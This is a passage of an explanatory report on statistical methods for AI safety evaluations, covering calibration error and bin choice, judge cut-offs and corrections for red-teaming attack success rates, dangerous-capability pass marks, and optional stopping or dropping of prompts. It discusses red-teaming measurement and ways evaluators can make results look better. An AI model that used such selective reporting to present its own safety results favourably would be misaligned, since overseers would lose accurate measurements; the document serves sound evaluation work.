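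Dai and Wang asked GPT-5.2 1,000 questions sampled from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and had it state its confidence from 0 to 100. They say the calibration error differs by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, but in their complete results it rises by 24%, from 0.082 with 10 bins to 0.102 with 20. With 15 bins it is 0.095, so GPT-5.2 would meet a requirement of an error below 0.09 with 10 bins but not with 15.

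The placement of the bins mattered even more. Ten bins of equal width gave 0.082, and ten bins with equal numbers of answers gave 0.051. Both effects are large because AI systems tend to give round numbers. Averaged over three datasets, GPT-5.2's three most common values made up 85% of its responses, and 95 alone made up 42%. With ten equal-width bins, answers at 95 and 100 share the top bin. With 20, they share it only if each bin includes its lower edge. *Binary Classifier Calibration* includes the lower edge, whereas *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) includes the upper one.

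Other studies found little sensitivity to the number of bins. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), the calibration error of Llama 3 on non-English questions stayed between 22.83% and 23.27% for every bin count from 10 to 25, probably because the model was overconfident at nearly every confidence level. When the gaps between confidence and accuracy all have the same sign, they don't cancel within a bin, so the number of bins makes no difference.

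*Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of calibrating systems that label every pixel of an image. The calibration errors changed little between 20 and 50 bins, and the ranking of the methods was stable. But an image has so many pixels that most of the weight falls on well-filled bins, and the comparison leaves out smaller numbers of bins, where cancellation is greatest. A variant that gives every non-empty bin equal weight changed more, because sparse bins count as much as full ones.

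Rankings were also stable in Dai and Wang's data. Asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 gave a lower error than a scale from 0 to 100, whether they used 10, 15 or 20 bins. On this evidence, an evaluator can usually trust a comparison made with one fixed set of bins, but should be wary of the error's absolute size.

### Rules for a single bin count

Futami and Fujisawa derive an upper limit on the expected distance between the binned error and the true one. For bins of equal width it is

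(1 + L) / B + √(2B ln 2 / n)

L is the steepest rate at which accuracy can change with confidence. The first term bounds the miscalibration that binning can hide, and it shrinks as the number of bins, B, grows. The second term bounds the noise and grows with B. Their sum is smallest when B grows in proportion to n^(1/3), where n is the number of answers, and the bound then shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3). With eight times as many answers, an evaluator should use twice as many bins, and the bound halves.

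If L is 1, the formula gives about 10 bins for 100 answers, 15 for 300 and 23 for 1,000. Evaluators don't know L, and if it is 3, the formula gives 36 bins for 1,000 answers. Even with the best B, the limit for 1,000 answers and L = 1 is about 0.27, which is larger than most errors anyone wants to measure. The result is therefore more useful for deciding how the bin count should grow with the number of answers than for choosing a specific count. Futami and Fujisawa also point out that the binned error is, on average, neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true one, because hidden cancellation lowers it and noise raises it.

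Researchers working with language models have used other rules to choose the number of bins. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses Sturges' rule, log₂ n + 1 rounded up for n answers, which gives 11 bins for 1,000 answers and only 21 for a million. The cube-root rule would give ten times as many bins for a million answers as for 1,000. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. It would reject four bins for the forty answers, because accuracy falls from 0.80 in group 2 to 0.60 in group 3. Both rules, like the rule for the number of strata, leave uncertainty about the choice out of the result.

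### Bayesian Binning into Quantiles

Bayesian Binning into Quantiles (BBQ), introduced by Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues in 2015, corrects a classifier's probabilities rather than measuring how wrong they are. An older method, histogram binning, replaces each score with the share of positive outcomes in its bin, but the user has to choose the number of bins. BBQ instead averages over many choices of that number.

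BBQ sorts the n scores and divides them into B bins with equal numbers of scores. It does this for values of B from ∛n/10 to 10∛n, so with 1,000 scores B ranges from 1 to 100. Each binning is a statistical model in which all the scores in bin b share one unknown probability θ_b of a positive outcome.

Every θ_b then needs a prior. BBQ uses a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and has the same effect as adding imaginary earlier observations. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues centre it on the midpoint of the bin and spread two imaginary observations over all B bins.

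With a beta prior, the marginal likelihood has an exact formula, so the method needs no sampling. The formula is simplest for the uniform prior of the 2014 paper, which treats every θ_b from 0 to 1 as equally likely:

p(D | M) = Π k_b! (n_b − k_b)! / (n_b + 1)!

The product runs over the bins, and k_b is the number of positive outcomes in bin b.

BBQ gives every binning the same prior probability, so a binning's weight is its share of the total marginal likelihood. The corrected probability for a score is the weighted average of the probabilities that the binnings assign to it.

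On simulated data with a classifier too simple for the task, BBQ reduced the calibration error from 0.28 to 0.03, while histogram binning reduced it to 0.07. In tests on 30 real datasets with three kinds of classifier, BBQ had a significantly better average rank on calibration error than every other method tested. On root mean squared error, it did about as well as isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls and doesn't require choosing a number of bins.

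The 2014 paper tests averaging more directly, by comparing an average over all possible binnings with the single most probable one. In its 11 published comparisons, averaging had lower calibration error in seven, higher in three, and tied in one. All three losses came from a set of heart scans with only 80 training cases. Both papers always measured calibration error with ten bins, so the researchers averaged over binnings when correcting probabilities but not when scoring the results.

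### Averaging the error or averaging the curve

An evaluator could use the same weights to average the calibration error. With the uniform prior, the forty answers give:

| Bins | Marginal likelihood | Weight | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.03 × 10⁻¹² | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.16 × 10⁻¹² | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 3.44 × 10⁻¹² | 0.52 | 0.125 |

The weighted average of the last column is 0.089.

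BBQ instead averages the curve that gives accuracy at each level of confidence. To follow it, the evaluator estimates accuracy under each binning, averages the estimates, and only then computes the calibration error. With a uniform prior, the estimated accuracy in a bin is (k_b + 1) / (n_b + 2). For group 1, this is 28/42 = 0.667 with one bin, 13/22 = 0.591 with two, and 5/12 = 0.417 with four.

| Group | Mean confidence | Averaged accuracy | Gap |
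|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.524 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.697 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.634 | 0.116 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.764 | 0.186 |

The mean gap is 0.094.

The two results are close only because two larger differences nearly offset each other. The one-bin error is 0.05 because gaps of opposite sign partly cancel inside the bin. But the one-bin curve assigns an accuracy of 0.667 to all four groups, and the mean gap between that accuracy and each group's own confidence is 0.125. If the evaluator computes this mean gap for each of the three curves and then averages the three, the result rises from 0.089 to 0.120.

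Averaging the curves before computing the calibration error lowers it again. In group 1, the one-bin curve lies above the stated confidence of 0.55 and the four-bin curve lies below it, so their average is close to 0.55. Across all groups, such offsetting reduces the error from 0.120 to 0.094.

Averaging the curve is easier to defend than averaging the three errors. The binnings are competing descriptions of how accuracy depends on confidence, and the weights measure how well each one fits the answers. Averaging the errors would include an error of 0.05 that the evaluator knows is the result of cancellation.

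Strictly, if Δ is the true calibration error, the averaging formula requires a full distribution for Δ from each binning, rather than either number. If we treat every answer as having its group's mean confidence, the mean of the combined distribution is about 0.14. It is higher because ten answers leave each group's accuracy uncertain, and uncertainty in either direction tends to widen an absolute gap. An evaluator who reports this mean should also give the interval, since a small sample can produce a high value for a well-calibrated system.

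All these numbers also depend on the prior. With BBQ's own prior, and each bin's mean confidence in place of its midpoint, the weights on one, two and four bins become 0.81, 0.16 and 0.03, and the averaged error falls from 0.089 to 0.052. This prior is equivalent to two imaginary observations, so each of four bins gets half an observation. A beta prior this weak puts most of its probability on accuracies near 0 or 1, so it penalises fine binnings whose bins contain both right and wrong answers.

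With only forty answers, the result depends largely on the assumptions, including the list of candidates. The three binnings don't include the hypothesis that the system is perfectly calibrated, yet the forty answers are about 19 times as probable under that hypothesis as under the four-bin model. If the evaluator added perfect calibration as a fourth candidate with an equal prior, it would receive 91% of the weight, and the averaged error would drop below 0.01.

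### How bins compare with strata

Bins meet the same two requirements as strata. The true calibration error is defined without bins, so every bin count estimates the same quantity, and every binning describes the same answers. Bins are easier than strata in one respect: because an answer is either right or wrong, each binning gives the data a probability without any further assumption about the distribution of the outcomes. The weights are therefore genuine marginal likelihoods and require no learning rate.

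Bins are harder to handle than strata because a calibration error takes the absolute value of the difference in each bin. Noise therefore mostly raises the error, and averaging the differences within a bin before taking absolute values can give a different result from averaging afterward. A stratified treatment effect adds up signed differences, so noise can raise or lower it, and the order of averaging and adding doesn't matter.

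The stratified estimates were all biased in the same direction, but a calibration error tends to be too low with few bins and too high with many. An average over bin counts may therefore be closer to the truth than either extreme. The weights don't ensure this, because they are higher for bin counts that describe the accuracy curve well, whether or not they give an accurate calibration error.

Averaging over different numbers of bins is legitimate, and the evaluator should average the calibration curve. This works best when there are enough answers that the prior has little effect, which the evaluator can check by repeating the calculation with a second reasonable prior.

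### Estimators that need no bins

Some measures avoid bins altogether. SmoothECE, which *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) uses, replaces them with a moving average. At each confidence level t, it averages the gaps between confidence and correctness, giving more weight to answers whose confidence is close to t:

∫ |(1/n) Σ K(t, c_i)(c_i − y_i)| dt

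Here c_i is the confidence of answer i, y_i is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and K is a bell curve of width σ. The absolute value has to be taken after the sum. In the paper it is inside the sum, which would give a perfectly calibrated system that always stated 75% an error of about 0.375. SmoothECE has no bin edges, so a small change in confidence can't abruptly move an answer to another bin. But σ now affects the result as the number of bins did. A large σ hides errors that cancel and a small one adds noise, so the evaluator needs a value for σ or a rule for choosing it.

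The Brier score does not use bins. It is the average of (c_i − y_i)², which is about 0.20 for the forty answers. But it estimates a different quantity from calibration error, because it also depends on how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Llama 3 had its worst calibration error in Chinese, at 41.94%, but its Brier score there was the second best among the non-English languages. The paper attributes this to a collapse in the system's ability in Chinese and advises against interpreting calibration where accuracy is no better than chance. An evaluator can report both measures, but averaging them would be meaningless.

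Kumar and colleagues recommend keeping the bins and reducing the noise with an estimator from weather forecasting, which subtracts from each squared gap the amount expected by chance. For the forty answers with four bins, the average squared gap is 0.0175 before the correction and slightly below zero after it. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that chance alone could explain the gaps.

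Evaluators may not need to choose bins for stated confidence. GPT-5.2 used only about 21 different values on the scale from 0 to 100, so an evaluator can treat each value as its own group. Calibration errors at different confidence values then cannot cancel. Accuracy will still be noisy for rare values, which the chance correction can address. A safety classifier that outputs a continuous score has no such natural groups, so the bin count, or the width of a moving average, is still a choice worth averaging over.

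## The threshold for counting a response as harmful

Moving the threshold for harm can change what "harmful" means, in which case the rates before and after the move measure different things. Changing the number of bins in a calibration error doesn't cause this problem, because every bin count estimates the same quantity. The responses alone also contain no evidence about which threshold is right. Both problems become manageable if people label some of the responses, because the labels define what the judge is supposed to detect.

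### From grades to an attack success rate

In red teaming, testers try to make an AI system misbehave. They usually summarise the results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a response counted as harmful. A judge, often another AI system, grades each response, for example from 1 for harmless to 5 for extremely harmful. The testers then pick a cut-off and count every response with that grade or higher as harmful.

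*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the cut-off matters, using 1,040 responses from two older AI systems, Llama 2 and Llama 3. With a judge that graded from 1 to 5, a cut-off of 3 gave an attack success rate of 4.6%. Counting only the top grade, a convention in published work, gave 1.3%. The cut-off matters most when many responses score in the middle of the scale. Another judge, which scored from 0 to 10, gave mostly scores near the ends of the scale, so its attack success rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% whatever the cut-off.

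Changing the judge can affect the measured harm rate as much as changing the threshold. *X-AgentRed* (2026), a test of AI agents that act for a user across several services, reports results from two judges on the same scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm in 46.0% of scenarios with Claude Opus 5 as the judge, but in 23.6% with GPT-5.6 as the judge. The rate was 19.6% when a scenario counted only if both judges found harm, and 50.0% when it counted if either did.

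Studies seldom explain what they count as harmful. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or let the judge decide what was harmful.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They treat each rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under a stated threat model, which specifies what kind of response counts as a success, what population of harmful requests the test represents, and what the attacker can do. Two rates can be meaningfully compared if they have conceptual coherence and measurement validity.

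Conceptual coherence means that the two quantities being estimated can be meaningfully compared. One study tested a new attack and an existing one against the same AI system. For the new attack, the researchers drew 392 responses to each request and counted the request as a success if the most harmful-looking response was harmful. For the existing attack, they drew one response per request. They reported success rates of 0.89 for the new attack and 0.31 for the existing one, and concluded that the new attack was more effective. With 392 tries, even a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. A larger sample would not make the two rates comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

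Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures its own estimand. The requests can undermine it. Of ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities in one published test set, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that would clearly violate the developer's policy if the system complied. Errors by the judge can undermine it too. Let θ be the true rate of harmful responses. A judge's sensitivity, se, is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its specificity, sp, is the share of harmless responses that it passes. The share q that it flags is then, on average,

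q = se × θ + (1 − sp) × (1 − θ)

In their example, two AI systems both have a true harmful-response rate of 0.5, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. It flags 76% of the harmful responses and 16% of the harmless ones from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second. The measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60, so the first system looks safer although the two are equally safe.

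On real responses, the choice of judge can change which model appears safer. In the test by Wan and colleagues, human labels gave Llama 2 and Llama 3 similar rates of harmful responses, 4.2% and 5.0%. The HarmBench classifier, a judge built for red teaming, gave 4.4% and 1.9%, which made Llama 3 appear safer. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which made Llama 2 appear safer.

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the criterion for harm from the judge that applies it, and a cut-off can belong to either. If the testers have no definition of harm apart from the judge's grades, the cut-off is part of the criterion, and each cut-off defines a different estimand. If they have defined harm independently, the cut-off is a setting of the judge. Changing it then affects how accurately they measure the rate of harm but doesn't change the estimand.

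### What an average over cut-offs measures

Suppose a judge grades 200 responses, and the testers have no definition of harm beyond the grades.

| Grade | Responses | Share with this grade or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100% |
| 2 | 40 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% |
| 4 | 14 | 10% |
| 5 | 6 | 3% |

Cut-offs of 2, 3, 4 and 5 give attack success rates of 40%, 20%, 10% and 3%, which average 18.25% with equal weights. Rescaling the mean grade of 1.73 from a 1–5 scale to a 0–1 scale gives the same value, (1.73 − 1) / 4 = 18.25%.

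The match is exact for any set of grades. A response with grade 4 counts as harmful under three of the four cut-offs (2, 3 and 4), so it adds three-quarters of a success to the average. A response with grade 2 adds one-quarter. Averaging over the cut-offs therefore gives each response partial credit in proportion to its grade, as a mean grade does.

Other weights only change the credits. With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on cut-offs 2 to 5, grades 2 to 5 earn credits of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, and the average is 12.2%. Choosing the weights means choosing how many mildly harmful responses are as bad as one extremely harmful response. That is a legitimate value judgment, but it doesn't follow from uncertainty about the right cut-off.

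A mean grade can be a useful metric, but it isn't an attack success rate, and it can hide differences that are visible in the separate rates. A hypothetical second AI system with 146 responses at grade 2 and 54 at grade 1 would also average 18.25%, although none of its responses would be graded above 2. The first system produced 40 responses above grade 2, including six with the highest grade. Anyone worried about serious harm would prefer the second system, despite the equal averages.

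### Why the grades cannot supply the weights

Bayesian model averaging would normally use the data to weight the candidates. Suppose the testers model the grades as independent draws, with unknown probabilities for the five grades, and treat every possible set of probabilities as equally likely in advance. The marginal likelihood of the 200 grades is

p(D | M) = 4! × 120! × 40! × 20! × 14! × 6! / 204!

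The formula contains the number of responses with each grade but no cut-off, because the testers apply the cut-off after the judge has finished grading. The data are therefore equally probable under all four cut-offs, so each cut-off keeps the probability it started with. If the testers start with a probability of 0.7 on a cut-off of 4, they end with 0.7. Neither more responses nor a better model of the grades would change these probabilities, because the marginal likelihood would still be the same for every cut-off.

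A cut-off for harm differs from the number of bins because it makes no prediction about the grades, whereas each binning made its own prediction about which answers would be right.

Testers could try to get round this by converting the grades into successes and failures at each cut-off and computing a marginal likelihood for each resulting list. With a uniform prior on the success rate, the marginal likelihood would be more than 10⁴⁶ times higher for a cut-off of 5 than for a cut-off of 2, but only because a list with 6 successes in 200 is easier to predict than a list with 80. The two lists are also different data, so their marginal likelihoods are not comparable.

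Averaging with the prior weights makes sense in one case, when a regulator has chosen a cut-off but not yet announced it. The rate under the regulator's rule is then a single unknown quantity, and a tester who gives cut-offs of 3 and 4 equal chances can reasonably expect a rate of 15%. However, the weights come entirely from beliefs about the regulator, and most readers would find it more useful to see the rates at the two cut-offs, 20% and 10%.

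### Correcting each cut-off with human labels

Human labels can give every cut-off the same quantity to estimate. In the test by Wan and colleagues, the first author labelled all 1,040 responses using a written criterion. For severe requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, a response counted as harmful if it agreed to the request and provided steps, even if the steps would not work. For milder requests, such as those for fake news, a response counted as harmful if its content would plausibly cause harm. Other criteria are possible, and Wan and colleagues call their labels a reference point, not the ground truth. Once testers adopt a criterion, however, θ is the share of responses that meet it, and every cut-off is an imperfect way of measuring θ.

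The testers can then correct for the judge's errors. Solving the earlier equation for θ, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

θ = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). The testers estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have assessed.

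Suppose that the calibration set for the 200 graded responses contains another 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses.

| Cut-off | Share flagged (q) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 6.7% | 3.9 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 7.4% | 5.3 |

The calculation is 0.05 / 0.75 for a cut-off of 4 and 0.06 / 0.81 for a cut-off of 3. The lower cut-off flags twice as many responses mainly because it produces more false alarms. With a specificity of 0.86, even an AI system that never produced a harmful response would have a measured rate of 14%.

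The two measured rates were 10 points apart, but the corrected rates differ by only 0.7 points, much less than either standard error. Averaging the corrected rates makes sense because both estimate the same θ. Equal weights give 7.0%, and weighting each estimate by its precision (one divided by its variance) gives 6.9%. This is not Bayesian model averaging in the strict sense, because the weights are not posterior probabilities, but the choice of weights hardly matters when the estimates agree. A tester who trusts the correction could also report only the corrected rate for the cut-off of 4, since it has the smaller standard error.

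The standard errors come from a formula that Lee and colleagues derive:

Var(θ̂) = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ̂)² sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ̂² se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here θ̂ is the corrected rate, n is the number of graded responses, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses in the calibration set. At a cut-off of 4, the uncorrected rate has a standard error of 2.1 points. Dividing by 0.75 raises it to 2.8, and uncertainty about the judge raises it to 3.9. Almost all of the last increase comes from uncertainty about specificity, because most responses are harmless. Using 180 harmless and 20 harmful responses for calibration, instead of 100 of each, would reduce the standard error to 3.6 points without extra labelling. Lee and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses a small pilot sample to choose the split.

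### When the correction fails

The correction becomes unstable when its divisor, se + sp − 1, is small. This divisor, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J for judges that marked exam answers right or wrong. When Mistral Large judged Gemma 3's biology answers, J was only 0.09, with a 95% interval that included zero. Dividing by 0.09 makes any error in the numerator about eleven times larger.

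Using one calibration set for several AI systems saves labelling, but it is also risky. It is sound if the judge's error rates depend only on whether a response is truly harmful. The same judge had a J of 0.38 on biology answers from Qwen 2.5, so its error rates also depended on which system it was judging. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, a shared correction ranked two systems in the wrong order with high confidence.

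Wan and colleagues' counts show how this can happen with harmful responses. The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 harmful responses from Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 from Llama 3. A single correction based on the pooled labels for both systems raises the classifier's harmful-response rate from 4.4% to 6.9% for Llama 2 and from 1.9% to 2.4% for Llama 3. The human labels gave 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, so the classifier had wrongly given Llama 2 the higher rate, and the correction widens the gap.

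Testers can avoid this by having people label a sample of responses from each AI system. They could then use PPI++, an estimator that starts with the rate in the labelled sample and uses the judge's verdicts on the remaining responses to reduce noise. Fiedler found it more stable than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the judge was poor. Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction because existing alternatives can become biased when the labelled sample differs from the responses under test, for example by containing a larger share of harmful ones. The better choice therefore depends on whether testers have more reason to worry that the judge treats systems differently or that their labelled sample is unrepresentative.

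### Pass marks for dangerous capabilities

Developers also set pass marks on finished scores. A pass mark is the score at which a developer treats an AI system as possibly having a dangerous capability, which may lead the developer to add safeguards. Unlike the cut-off for counting a response as harmful, a pass mark does not affect the score itself. Averaging candidate pass marks would not help developers find the true one, because there is no true value to estimate. The right mark depends on how harmful it would be to act too early or too late.

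In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic counted a score above 0.80 on each of two long virology tasks as a notable capability. The model scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other.

It is less clear whether Anthropic set the 0.80 mark before seeing the scores. The tasks are older than the system, since Anthropic had already listed long-form virology tasks in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, but the 2026 card introduces the mark without a date. The evidence is better for another test in the 2026 card, on designing RNA sequences. For that test, Anthropic kept its marks on the metrics from earlier cards and set none for two metrics it had started reporting more recently.

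When a developer picks the mark matters more for the score of 0.81 than for 0.87, because a developer who picked it after seeing the scores could put 0.81 on either side with a small adjustment. If both scores had a standard error of 0.03, the chance that the true score was above 0.80 would be about 63% for the first task and 99% for the second. Running the test more often would reduce this uncertainty in the scores.

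Exceeding the mark did not trigger safeguards by itself. Anthropic treated the scores as one part of the evidence that Mythos 5.1 might help people with basic training to make known biological or chemical weapons, and it had already applied safeguards to earlier systems on that assumption. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached its higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, and relied heavily on experts' assessments of the system's weaknesses to do so. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed with that conclusion but objected that it depended too much on the subjective judgement of a few experts. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the next version. Mowshowitz (2026) also agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but asked what higher number would have changed the decision.

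OpenAI can more clearly claim to have set its levels in advance. It published its Preparedness Framework, which defines levels of dangerous capability, in December 2023, well before its systems approached those levels. But when it announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, the highest level, it relied on expert assessments as well as test results.

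## The number and choice of prompts

Running a safety test with 400 prompts instead of 100 only produces more data. It doesn't change what counts as a failure, as moving a threshold can, or any assumption about the AI system. There is nothing to average, because the result from the first 100 prompts is an earlier, noisier version of the result from all 400. Readers need to know why the evaluators stopped when they did, whether they left any prompts out, and which requests the prompts represent.

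### A set of prompts is not a hypothesis

Suppose an AI system fails on 2 of the first 100 prompts and on 16 of all 400. The failure rate is 2% on the smaller set and 4% on the larger one. An evaluator who treats the two sizes as competing models might weight them by their marginal likelihoods. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, a particular sequence of n replies with k failures has the marginal likelihood

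p(D) = k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

This is 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ for the first 100 prompts and 1.6 × 10⁻³¹ for all 400. The value for the smaller set is about 10²⁵ times larger, so that set would receive almost all the weight.

It comes out ahead only because it contains less data. The larger set includes the smaller one, so

p(all 400) = p(first 100) × p(next 300 | first 100)

and the factor of 10²⁵ is the inverse of the last term. Any particular sequence of 300 further replies is extremely improbable, and only the larger set has to account for them. A single prompt would beat both sets, with a marginal likelihood of 1/2.

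The factor also depends on how the evaluator records the results. If they record the number of failures but not their order, the marginal likelihoods become 1/101 and 1/401, and the factor drops from 10²⁵ to about 4. In a valid comparison, both models describe the same data, so this change would multiply both marginal likelihoods by the same number and leave their ratio unchanged.

Equal weights are no better. They give an average of 3%, but the first 100 prompts contribute to both results, so each of them counts five times as much as each of the other 300. The evaluator should use all 400 prompts instead of averaging. With a uniform prior, the 95% interval for the failure rate is then 2.5% to 6.4%. The first 100 prompts alone give an interval of 0.6% to 7.0%, which is consistent with the result from all 400.

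Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend this kind of interval for small evaluations. The usual alternative adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which for 2 failures in 100 gives an impossible range of −0.7% to 4.7%. If the system never fails, the usual interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and checked how often each interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. The Bayesian interval and the Wilson score interval, a non-Bayesian formula designed for proportions, both performed well. The simulation drew its true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which favours that method. But in further tests with other distributions, the Bayesian interval generally contained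 the true rate at least as often as the usual interval.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Evaluators might plan to run 400 prompts and stop after 100 because two failures look like a good result. Many Bayesians would say that this doesn't matter. If θ is the true failure rate and x the replies so far, the probability of seeing those replies and then stopping is

p(x | θ) × s(x)

where s(x) is the probability that the evaluators stop after seeing x. It depends on the replies but not on θ, so it cancels when they apply Bayes's rule. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) traces the underlying principle to the statistician George Barnard, who argued in the 1940s that conclusions should not depend on the stopping rule. Two failures in 100 prompts give an interval of 0.6% to 7.0% whether the evaluators planned to stop there or not. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) goes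 further and concludes that experimenters cannot fool anyone by stopping early in secret, as long as they report a Bayes factor, the ratio of two marginal likelihoods for the same data.

Critics reply that early stopping raises the error rate. Suppose an AI system passes if the posterior probability that its failure rate is below 5% is at least 95%. With a uniform prior, the system can fail at most 1 of 100 prompts or 12 of 400. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 5% passes a single test of 400 prompts about 3.6% of the time. If the evaluators also check after the first 100 prompts and stop if the system passes, its chance of passing rises to about 6.6%. More checks raise it further, and with unlimited prompts and a check after each one, the system would eventually pass.

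Early stopping also biases the reported rate. Suppose the true failure rate is 4%, and the evaluators stop at 100 prompts if they have seen at most two failures and otherwise run all 400. They will stop early 23% of the time, and their reported rate will average 3.6%.

If the prior matches the actual spread of failure rates among the systems tested, at least 95% of the systems that pass will have a true failure rate below 5%, whatever the stopping rule. But a uniform prior gives even odds that a system fails on more than half of all harmful prompts, and few evaluators believe that about a system trained to refuse them. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) reports that several Bayesians who used a standard default prior were asked whether they would bet on it, and most said no. The paper also reports that conclusions are more sensitive to the prior under optional stopping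 than with a fixed sample size.

The cancellation also requires that s(x) contain everything that influenced the decision to stop. *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (2017) explains that a one-sided rule, which stops only on favourable evidence, leaves the posterior unchanged. It adds that a rule can be informative to outsiders if the analyst chose it using undisclosed data. If the evaluators knew from a private trial that the hardest prompts came late in the list, an informed reader could learn something about the failure rate from their decision to stop at 100. Randomising the prompt order removes this particular problem.

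Evaluators can also stop sampling when the estimate is precise enough, rather than when the result looks good. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes sampling until the intervals reach a width set in advance. This rule isn't entirely neutral for failure rates, because intervals are narrower when failures are rare, but it gives evaluators much less opportunity to stop when the results are good by chance.

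### Dropping prompts after seeing results

Now suppose the evaluators run all 400 prompts, look at the 16 failures, and decide that 10 of them came from badly worded prompts. They drop those 10 prompts and report 6 failures in 390, or 1.5%.

Unlike a stopping rule, this selection doesn't cancel. When evaluators stop early, they still report every reply they collected. Here, whether a reply appears in the report depends on whether it was a failure. If the evaluators keep a share r_f of the failures and a share r_s of the safe replies, the reported rate q satisfies, on average,

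q / (1 − q) = θ / (1 − θ) × r_f / r_s

In this case r_f is 6/16 and r_s is 1, so a true rate of 4% produces a reported rate of 1.5%. Readers can correct for the selection if they know both shares. Otherwise they can't tell whether a low reported rate comes from a safe system or a heavily edited test, and a larger test wouldn't help, because it would only measure q more precisely. Any analysis of the reported data therefore needs a model of the selection, with a prior on r_f and r_s if nobody recorded them.

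Some prompts should be removed, such as harmless requests in a test of harmful ones. But the evaluators have to apply the criterion for removal to every prompt, not only to those that produced failures. If 10 of the 16 failing prompts were badly worded, the same may be true of 240 of the other 384. Removing those as well would leave 6 failures in 150 prompts, which is 4% again. A reviewer who cannot see the replies can apply the criterion without favouring either result.

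Excluding a prompt can determine a study's main finding, even when there is a good reason to exclude it. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested how much prompt wording affects scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Across four prompts, wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Messing excluded the fifth prompt because it broke a rule that all prompts must ask for the same answer format. That reason doesn't depend on the score, and readers can judge the exclusion for themselves because he reports both figures.

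### Prompts as a sample from a population

Averaging over sets of prompts fails because the sets are not rival hypotheses. A hierarchical model instead treats the prompts as a sample from a population. Each prompt has its own failure probability, and these probabilities vary around a population mean θ with variance σ_b². Repeated runs of the same prompt also vary, with an average variance of σ_w². If the evaluators run n prompts m times each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

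σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (nm)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same split and calls the two parts data variance and prediction variance. Adding more prompts reduces both, but running the same prompts more times reduces only prediction variance.

When each outcome is either a failure or not, σ_b² and σ_w² add up to θ(1 − θ), which is 0.0384 for a failure rate of 4%. Suppose three-quarters of this variance lies between prompts, so that σ_b² is 0.0288 and σ_w² is 0.0096.

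| Prompts (n) | Runs per prompt (m) | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 1.77 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 2.73 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.96 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1.70 |

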